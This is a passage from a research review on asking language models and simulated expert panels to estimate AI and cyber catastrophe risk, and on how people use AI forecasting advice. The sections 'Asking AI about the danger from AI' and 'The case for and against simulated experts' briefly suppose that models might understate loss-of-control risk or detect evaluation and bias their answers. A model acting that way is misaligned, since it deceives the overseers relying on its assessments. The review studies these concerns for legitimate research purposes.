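Someone who wants several AI opinions should therefore look for models that make different mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a program to combine forecasts from 15 models, and the program gave more weight to models with unusual errors than to models that were accurate on their own. But nobody knows which models' errors differ on the risk of extinction.

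### Echoes or self-knowledge?

Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, modified by developers' alignment choices. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, but the share of models that drew on such sources may be higher.

Language models have many estimates near 10% to repeat. *The Precipice* gives AI about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), leaders of AI companies have mentioned 10% to 25%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said 10% to 20% and described anyone's estimate as "really just making a wild guess". Models that repeat these numbers add no new evidence, and 241 of them can make a few people's guesses look like a broad consensus.

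In *AI Roundtable Poll · 6 models*, an informal poll by the software company Opper, one model cited surveys with median estimates of 5% to 10% for extinction-level events. It then chose 25% as the closest available option, although 0% was closer.

Kauk also considers a rival explanation, that models are beginning to understand their own abilities. Other researchers have found that language models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly and can describe some tendencies they picked up in training. If more capable models understand their abilities better, this might partly explain their higher estimates.

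The results for newer models count against this. Kauk's models were released between May 2023 and November 2026, and the newer ones are generally far more capable than older ones at the same price. If the estimates followed capability, they should have risen with release date. Kauk found no clear increase, though the margin of error leaves room for a modest one. The question is also about future AI, so even perfect information about a model's own abilities would leave its successors' abilities uncertain.

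Kauk proposes two tests. One would check whether models' estimates follow their measured capabilities rather than their prices. The other would leave published risk estimates out of a model's training data and see whether its answer stayed the same.

The second test is better, because capable models may also have memorized more of what people have written. But it would be difficult to run. Talkie's builders tried to exclude everything written after 1930 and failed, and estimates of AI risk appear all over the recent web. Even with the numbers removed, a model could learn from the remaining arguments that AI is dangerous. Later models may also train on reports that language models gave a risk of 10%, which could skew future surveys.

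### How stable are the answers?

Kauk used a single English prompt. The average of five runs was fairly reliable, but this shows only that models give similar answers when the same prompt is repeated.

Rewording the question can change models' answers a lot. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 5 models*, three of five models put the chance that superintelligent AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment at 26% to 50%. That question assumes superintelligence and compares people's future position with that of pet cats. A forum post, *Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk*, reports that Anthropic's model gave that range during a long conversation. When the user pasted part of the conversation into a new session, the model would not give a number. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the range in Kauk's survey is narrow partly because it used one prompt.

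Researchers can test stability without waiting to see what happens by checking whether a model's probabilities fit together. For example, the chance of extinction from AI can't be higher than the chance of extinction from any cause. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They counted a failure if a model's answers were at least about as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model of the time, broke the rule that those two chances must add up to 100% on 58% of questions from forecasting sites.

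More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, especially those that handled conditional probabilities well. That makes these checks attractive for long-term risks, and the researchers released 3,000 of them for questions that resolve by 2028. But a model can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

The checks are also weak where a ranking most needs them. Paleka and colleagues measure the inconsistency between a probability *p* that an event happens and a probability *q* that it doesn't as

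−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)),

and count 0.01 or more as a failure. Suppose a model puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, but gives survival a 99% chance when asked separately. The second answer implies a risk of 1%, ten times higher. The measure comes to about 0.005, so the model passes.

Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about stock prices and calculated how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against the answers. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the money staked, depending on the model. For the most consistent model, it was three to four times larger on questions about prices two to ten years ahead than on questions about the next day.

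Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made that model less consistent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Asking about all the events in a single prompt almost removed the inconsistency, while averaging repeated answers helped only a little. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models did very well on two consistency measures, perhaps because it looked at how they divided probability among the possible outcomes of a single event.

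Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to read a forecaster's reasoning on related questions and reconcile the answers. This reduced inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. A model without that training removed all the inconsistencies but made the Brier score about 4% worse.

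### Do models have their own attitude to risk?

Ranking risks also involves deciding how cautious to be, and a model may apply its own level of caution. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 100 people on three simulated tasks: flying a drone in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and investing money. Participants rated the danger and then made a decision, so the researchers could separate how risky a situation seemed from how much risk the participant would take.

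Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, xAI's Grok 4, was the least cautious in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok included, the order in the drone task had no statistically significant relationship to the order in the other tasks. The claim of a general attitude therefore depends heavily on leaving out one of the six models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) questions such profiles more generally.

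Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people did. They attribute this to alignment, which they think pushes models towards an average of human preferences. That is plausible, but a sample of six will usually cover a narrower range than a sample of a hundred. If Sun and colleagues are right, a funder who consults several models may get much the same level of caution from each, even though the people affected by the decision differ widely. None of the tasks involved a catastrophe, so the study can't show how a model would weigh a small chance of extinction against a more likely disaster that people would survive.

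### Asking AI about the danger from AI

The companies that train language models decide how the models should answer questions about AI, and they benefit or suffer from what the public believes about its dangers. They don't have the same stake in answers about asteroids. The direction of any bias isn't obvious, because a company might want its model to reassure customers or to sound as worried as its own leaders do. In Opper's five-model poll, Grok 4.1 Fast chose 1% to 10%, and its explanation mentioned its developer, xAI.

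Models from 33 developers in several countries gave similar answers in Kauk's survey, which makes it less likely that one company's influence explains the results. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American developers, but a test of all regions together found no significant difference. Developers could still all push their models in the same direction, for instance by rewarding moderate answers to controversial questions. The survey covered only models that developers had post-trained for chat, instructions or reasoning. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help show how much post-training changes the answer.

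Loss of control was the most common cause in the models' answers, and a system with goals its developers didn't intend might have a reason to understate that danger. Its reassurance would then be least reliable in the situation people were worried about. There is no evidence that this affected Kauk's results, but the survey couldn't have detected it.

Human experts have interests too, and many work for AI companies, but people can question them about those interests and hold them to account for their advice. A model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its number, as Kimi-K2's forecast of American interest rates showed. A model's arguments are more useful than its probability, because readers can check an argument whoever wrote it.

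### A single probability is not a ranking

Kauk asked about only one risk, so the survey can't be used to rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war. The models' 10% isn't comparable to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's estimates for other hazards, because the tournament's questions stopped at 2100 and counted deaths, while Kauk's has no deadline and includes disempowerment.

No published study appears to have asked language models to rank several catastrophic risks. The closest examples are Opper's informal polls. One asked which of three hazards was most likely to cause human extinction, and at least two models ranked epidemics first, nuclear war second and natural disasters third. AI wasn't on the list. Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models* asked about the collapse of civilisation within five years, and models including Claude Opus 4.6 chose war between great powers, ahead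 of rogue AI and bioterrorism. The two orders don't contradict each other, because the hazards, the outcome and the period all differed. The models could also read one another's answers, so their agreement is even weaker evidence.

A ranking could be more reliable than the probabilities behind it. If a model overestimates the probability of every hazard by a factor of three, the order doesn't change. But a bias that affects only one hazard can change the order, and developers have more reason to influence a model's answers about AI than about any other hazard. AI might also rank too high because people have published so many alarming estimates of the risk from it.

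A proper study would give each model the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline for every hazard. It would ask about the hazards separately and together, vary the wording and the order, and check whether the probabilities are consistent with each other. It could then show whether a ranking stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, though not whether the ranking is right. At the prices Kauk paid, asking about six hazards instead of one would cost a few hundred dollars at most.

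## Simulated expert panels that estimate cyber risk

Kauk asked 241 language models for the risk of extinction from AI without giving them any evidence or a chance to revise. Researchers who estimate the damage from cyberattacks instead give a model a briefing, have it play several experts, and let each simulated expert reconsider its answer after receiving a summary of the others' answers. This is the closest researchers now come to delegating risk assessment, because the model supplies numbers that would otherwise come from specialists. The simulated experts' estimates are close to those of human experts for probabilities but often differ widely for quantities, and nobody knows how accurate the human experts are.

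### The Delphi method with 272 people

The simulated panels copy the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. Panel members answer anonymously and receive feedback in rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the others.

MIT FutureTech used this method in its survey of 24 AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey in full. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. In later rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

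The survey set thresholds for catastrophe of a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, and also counted intangible harms on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues admit that these outcomes may not be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column applies if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks, while the others apply if they add nothing to what they do now.

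| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive races to develop AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
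| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The top five are nearly tied on severity, and their intervals for the chance of catastrophe all overlap. Sorting by that chance puts centralisation of power ahead of competitive races. With pragmatic measures, competitive races also fall behind environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), neither of which is in the top five.

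The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, people's overreliance on AI ranked eighth, compared with 20th by severity. The severity ranking may therefore partly reflect who specialises in what.

After three rounds of feedback, the experts still disagreed about how much probability to give to catastrophe, their biggest disagreement about severity. Saeri and colleagues also point out that the experts have no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

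### Replacing the panel with a language model

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, test a version in which language models play every part:

1. The researchers write a briefing that defines the quantity and supplies evidence and assumptions.
2. A model answers as five different *personas*, which are descriptions of experts such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each persona gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons.
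3. A model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments without naming anyone.
4. Each persona reads the summary, then revises or confirms its estimate.
5. The researchers combine the final estimates, usually by taking the mean or the median.

Repeating one human study this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz couldn't check estimates of unknown risks, so they tested the personas on similar quantities with known values. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity exercises, hid one result at a time, and asked for the missing figure. GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the remaining agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models' estimates correlated with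 the true figures at 0.91 to 0.98.

When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the exercises, the correlations within each type of task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. The estimates therefore relied heavily on the models' prior information about the agents. For example, one persona's estimate of 30% came from ranking an agent below one that had scored 38% and above one that had scored 22.5%.

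This test is sensible, but it is much easier than estimating a catastrophe, because the answer usually lies between known results for similar systems. On one set of exercises, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, so the personas had to extrapolate. The test used only one round, so it can't show whether feedback improves the estimates. The personas' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of exercises.

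### Agreement on order and agreement on level

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and colleagues had earlier asked two panels of security experts how likely attackers were to succeed at developing malware with an AI's help. The experts assumed a 25% chance without AI, then gave estimates for AI systems able to solve each of five increasingly difficult exercises. The table shows how far other panels' estimates were from those of human panel A.

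| Compared with human panel A | Average difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12.8 percentage points |
| Human panel B | 16.6 percentage points |

Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the five cases in the same order as the people did, but its estimates were higher. The agreement on order is not very impressive, because anyone who assumes that more capable AI helps attackers more would produce the same ranking. The higher estimates don't clearly count against the model either, because the two human panels differed from each other by even more.

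Agreement on the order of probabilities may seem to be enough for a risk ranking, but it isn't if the hazards do different amounts of harm. In this invented example, a simulated panel adds 13 percentage points to every human estimate:

| Attack | Damage if it succeeds | Human probability | Human expected loss | Simulated probability | Simulated expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $30 million | 10% | $3 million | 23% | $6.9 million |
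| Y | $10 million | 40% | $4 million | 53% | $5.3 million |

Both panels give Y a higher probability of success than X, and Y also has the higher expected cost under the human panel's estimates. The simulated panel's probabilities are 13 percentage points higher, which more than doubles X's probability but raises Y's by only a third, so X's expected cost becomes the higher of the two.

The level of the estimates also matters to regulators. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks and would require action. With pragmatic measures, the experts put five of the 24 AI risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%. Adding 13 percentage points to every estimate would put all of them above 10%.

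Simulated and human panels tend to differ more on distant outcomes. Lorenz and Fritz used two models to repeat a 2019 study in which 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050, under strong warming, both models gave medians of about 65 mm, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. The original study came out before the models' training ended, so its results may even have been in their training data.

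The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 newer measurements, which differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 to 0.2 mm for each ice sheet. Its median estimate for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that a revision of this size is correct. The result shows that a model can easily update a long-range estimate, but nobody can yet check whether the new estimate is better.

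### From attack steps to annual losses

The most ambitious use of simulated experts so far is a set of nine cyber risk models that Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built with the help of human specialists. Each covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The models estimate

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

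An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the previous steps succeeded. If an attack has six steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has a 1.6% chance. If AI raises the chance of each step to 60%, the chance for the whole attack rises to 4.7%, about three times as high.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say they split the risk up this way because people can then see which step they disagree about, and because a forecast that damage will rise tenfold is easier to prove wrong than a warning that it will rise "significantly". A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about the project, guessed that asking experts directly for the total would work better. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches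 on these scenarios.

The modellers first estimate each factor for attackers without AI, mainly from past attacks. Experts then estimate how that factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a particular exercise. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, there were ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so a full set was 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

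The nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the simulated experts' ranges and calculated the loss each time, which gave a distribution of possible losses.

### How close the simulated experts came

Only the ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison with people. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

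Multiplying the factors makes such errors larger. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the true expected loss would be about 37 times the estimate. The actual difference between the human and simulated estimates was smaller, but in some cases the human estimates implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues suspect that their simulated experts systematically underestimated total risk.

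The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human ones did. Human experts gave more weight to extreme losses as AI became more capable, but the simulated estimates showed no such pattern. Their ranges were often too narrow as well, which can lower the expected loss even when the most likely value goes up. For quantities, the models use a distribution with an average of

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6.

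Suppose the damage without AI could be anywhere from $2 million to $100 million, with $10 million most likely. The average is about $24 million. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $12 million, but gives a range of only $8 million to $16 million, the average falls to $12 million. The model's estimate of expected damage therefore halves, even though the expert thinks AI makes attacks more damaging.

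Something like this happened in two of the nine scenarios, where the models' results implied that 2025's AI had reduced the risk. The simulated experts had also argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, so the narrow ranges explain only part of the result.

The simulated experts' estimates of an AI's effect on risk also sometimes fell as the exercises it could solve got harder. This should never have happened, because the experts worked from the premise that an AI able to solve a hard exercise could solve all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that a simulated expert may have given too much weight to how relevant a particular exercise was. The difficulty ranking could also be wrong, since it relied partly on how quickly the fastest human team solved each exercise, and a slow exercise may be tedious rather than hard.

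The human estimates in the ransomware study rose steadily, but perhaps only because the experts saw all the exercises at once and adjusted their answers to be consistent. The estimates also rose steadily in Lorenz and Fritz's malware comparison, where each persona could see its earlier answers. This supports that explanation, though the studies differed in other ways.

### When feedback removes a correct answer

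Murray and colleagues used only one round of estimates from their simulated experts, because a second barely changed the quality. Lorenz and Fritz, one of whom also worked on the cyber risk models, repeated the ransomware study with two rounds and found that feedback can make the estimates worse.

One question was about the average ransom. According to the briefing, the amount paid was $550,000 and 30% of victims pay. The human experts assumed the question covered only victims who pay, so they started from $550,000. In both simulated panels, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, the average across all victims.

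The fifth Claude Opus 4.1 persona used the human experts' interpretation and answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary showed that one estimate was much higher than the others, the persona lowered its answer to $275,000, explaining that its first answer had been an outlier. The fifth GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had confused the size of a ransom with the chance of payment.

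When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. Because the panel was simulated, they could read the models' reasoning, find the problem and run the panel again. But the human answers had shown that something was wrong. Without them, the similar figures from eight of the ten personas could have passed for a consensus.

The personas added little variety. In the first round, different personas on the same model gave estimates about 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same persona on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. Feedback cut the difference between personas to 0.5 points but barely changed the difference between models. Five personas on one model therefore provide little more than one opinion, and like the 241 models in Kauk's survey, they can agree without being right. Lorenz and Fritz consider disagreement between models a better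 sign of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel.

Different models can also be wrong in different directions. These are the final medians for the number of groups carrying out this type of attack, assuming the most capable AI in the study:

| Panel | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Starting figure, without AI | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 |
| Human experts | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 |

Claude Opus 4.1 gave almost six times the human estimate, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to give lower quantities than the same experts. The prompts also differed, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, raising every simulated estimate would improve some panels and make others worse. The models' reasons don't help much in choosing between their estimates, because GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 listed the same limits on the number of attackers but gave very different estimates.

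### The case for and against simulated experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed whether simulated panels could replace human ones. Murray co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an outside review, but it covers the objections seriously.

The main argument for simulating experts is that very few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity or biology. Those who do are expensive, and a detailed risk model needs more estimates than they have time to give. Good general forecasters could provide some of these estimates, but they may not know enough to judge how AI would affect one step of an attack. Murray and colleagues add that simulated experts, like AI forecasters, would be useful even if they only matched people.

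Some workshop participants worried that the approach is new and lacks evidence. Simulated estimates reflect the models' training data. Jackson and colleagues cite research showing that these estimates can favour well-documented situations and vary between models.

Using AI to estimate the danger from AI is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may detect when people are evaluating them and bias their answers. Lorenz and Fritz's tests on questions with known answers are mildly reassuring, because GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated AI agents' abilities with little overall bias. But a model that biased its answers to hide a danger might still give accurate figures where researchers could check them.

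Legitimacy is also a problem, because officials may trust a human panel more than a simulated one even if the simulated one is more accurate. Jackson and colleagues favour combining simulated estimates with human oversight.

They also think that agreement on ranking can be useful even when the estimates differ. Two risk models might give different figures for annual damage but rank the same defence as the most helpful of three. This reasoning works better for comparing defences against one hazard than for comparing different hazards, because the errors in the estimates may differ in size between hazards.

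Hazards that are easy to model could also rank too high. Workshop participants noted that many current risk models cover only some of the ways a hazard could cause harm, so their totals may understate the risk. Cyberattacks could rank above loss of control over AI simply because researchers had modelled more cyber scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Centralisation of power, fourth on Saeri and colleagues' list, may be another such risk.

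### How accurate are the human experts?

A simulated panel's agreement with human experts is evidence of its accuracy only if the experts are accurate themselves. The two malware panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, so at least one panel must have been off by an average of 8.3 points or more. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of panel A, so it was at least 11.6 points from panel B on average. If panel B had been the only one available, the model would have looked much less like a human expert.

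The nine ransomware experts' answers also had problems. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting figure without AI, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this person ignored the starting figure. Another gave the same answers for every level of AI capability. The modellers also checked whether experts further from the group average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation averaged only 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.80.

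Other human estimates of AI-related risks are also uncertain. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts how likely an attack causing at least $10 billion in damage was in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to create self-spreading malicious software was widely available. The study reports that its sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

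*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* allows a rare comparison between experts' expectations and what happened. In the study, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated how language models would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if the models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

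Specialists and forecasters expected those abilities no earlier than 2030, but according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, an announcement of the results, models already had some of them. A simulated panel that matched these people perfectly would have made the same mistake, and a funder who used the 0.3% estimate could have underestimated the risk by a factor of up to five and ranked it too low. As in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a mistake about the speed of AI progress doesn't by itself discredit the estimate of danger, which here is 1.5%.

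Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts of a risk model against experiments. For example, researchers can measure how much AI improves novices' performance on a security exercise, then compare the result with the human and simulated experts' predictions. This would be a better test than asking whether the two kinds of expert agree. Murray and colleagues point out that such experiments can't realistically reproduce an attack by a powerful state, and that they measure only existing AI systems.

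## Experiments on people who forecast with AI advice

Researchers who simulate expert panels generally want people to oversee the results. In Murray and colleagues' cyber risk models, one specialist checked thousands of simulated estimates. Such oversight helps only if people use a model's output well. Experiments show that advice from a language model can make ordinary people's forecasts more accurate, but that people also follow bad advice and reject good advice. None of these experiments included a question about a global catastrophe.

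### Good and bad assistants

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, run in November 2023. The researchers asked 991 people recruited online six questions about the end of that year, such as how many commercial flights would be operating worldwide and how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Everyone could consult a chatbot. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, told to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model, told to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group used an older, weaker model, told not to forecast.

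The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the true number, limited the effect of extreme values, and rescaled the errors to average them across questions. A lower average error means more accurate forecasts.

| Assistant | Average error, six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
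| Superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Deliberately poor instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Users of the good assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and users of the poor assistant had 28% less. The difference between the two assistants' users was not significant, even though the poor assistant's own forecasts were worse on every question. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

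Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that many participants had little idea how large the answers should be, so almost any figure of roughly the right size helped. One question asked for the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power, and some people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The median forecast among the poor assistant's users was about 100,000 times higher than the others', and much closer to the truth. Excluding that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%, though the researchers hadn't planned this analysis.

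The last column supports the simpler explanation. Wild guesses raise a group's average error but hardly affect its median forecast. The poor assistant lowered the average error but nearly doubled the error of the median forecast. It apparently helped people who would otherwise have guessed wildly, but misled those who already had a reasonable answer. Experts who rank global risks usually know the rough figures, so bad advice might do them more harm than good.

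No group worked without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether AI advice is better than none. It is also out of date, because GPT-4-Turbo is a weak forecaster by current standards. The researchers expected the value of a human partner to change. They note that people could improve on a chess computer's play for about ten years, until computers became much stronger.

### When a person makes the forecast worse

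A more recent tournament suggests that business forecasting may be reaching that point. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and models which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were raising money in autumn 2025, and all had started after the models' training ended. The researchers registered the predictions publicly before the results were known. People and models read the same 500-word summaries, which left out the projects' names and the amounts raised so far.

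Each of 19 language models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons between them. Three investors with business-school training were filmed ranking all 30 projects on paper, without using any technology. The table shows how well each ranking matched the final order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

| Ranking | Correlation with money raised |
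|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro combined with GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro combined with the best investor | 0.67 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |

The best model scored 0.74 alone, but 0.67 when its judgement was combined with the best investor's. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which human review makes a strong model's output worse.

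The evidence for the trap is weaker than it looks in the table. With only 30 projects, even the gap between Gemini and the best investor narrowly missed statistical significance, so the much smaller drop from 0.74 to 0.67 could easily be luck. The researchers also used a formula to combine finished rankings, so nobody saw the model's answer and decided how to use it. A person who knew when to defer to the model might have done better.

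The researchers also identified the best model only after seeing the results. Someone choosing in advance might have picked a worse model, which a human partner might have improved on. When they repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' accuracy ranking correlated with the original ranking at only about 0.54.

The five projects that the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the actual top five, whereas the best investor's five picks raised only 50% as much. The managers' ranking was worse overall than that investor's, but most of their mistakes were about projects that raised little. An adviser can therefore have a good average record and still be wrong about the top of the list, which matters to anyone who ranks hazards in order to fund work on the first few.

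Simple arithmetic shows when averaging two forecasts helps. Suppose the model's typical error is 1, the person's is *k*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The average of the two forecasts has an expected squared error of

(1 + *k*² + 2*rk*) ÷ 4,

which is lower than the model's own only if *k*² + 2*rk* is less than 3. If their errors are independent, the person can be up to 1.73 times as inaccurate as the model and still improve the average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.30.

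A funder could give the less accurate forecaster less weight, but choosing the right weight requires knowing how accurate each one is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out what people can guarantee when they know how good their own judgement is but not how good the AI's is. In their basic model, people can be sure that some use of the advice will improve their forecasts only if

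γ < δ × (the share of the variation in their own estimates that is error).

Here δ is the lowest covariance the person considers possible between the AI's answers and the truth, and γ is the highest they consider possible between the AI's errors and their own. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. If δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variation in someone's estimates is error, γ must be below 0.2. A better forecaster's errors must overlap less with the AI's, so if only 10% of the variation is error, γ must be below 0.05.

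The condition always holds if the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the person. But Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tend to make the same mistakes on forecasting and social-science questions. Telling the model to focus on what others might have missed reduced this overlap but did not reliably remove it. Nobody can estimate δ for human extinction.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

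People can rely too much on a system's advice (*automation bias*) or reject it in favour of their own judgement, despite evidence that the system is better (*algorithm aversion*).

Rejecting correct automated advice and deferring to incorrect advice have both contributed to deaths. In 1988 the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. In 2003 errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification, together with a practice of deferring to the automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

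*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

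Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with moderate scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

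The right-hand end of this curve is uncertain because few people had high scores. Three quarters were below about 0.31 on an index that reached nearly 0.9. Changing an answer also isn't necessarily a mistake. People who did badly in the practice rounds changed their answers more often, which is sensible if the adviser is better at the task than they are. The 25% is therefore evidence of greater reliance, but it isn't by itself evidence of automation bias.

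For forecasts of numbers, researchers often measure reliance by how far a person moves towards the advice:

(final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (advice − first forecast).

Someone who starts at 40, receives advice of 60 and ends at 50 has moved halfway to the advice and scores 0.5. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment with 69 people, the average score was 0.38 for one AI adviser, 0.41 for another and 0.44 for a human expert. This score also measures influence, and 0.4 could be too high or too low depending on how good the advice was.

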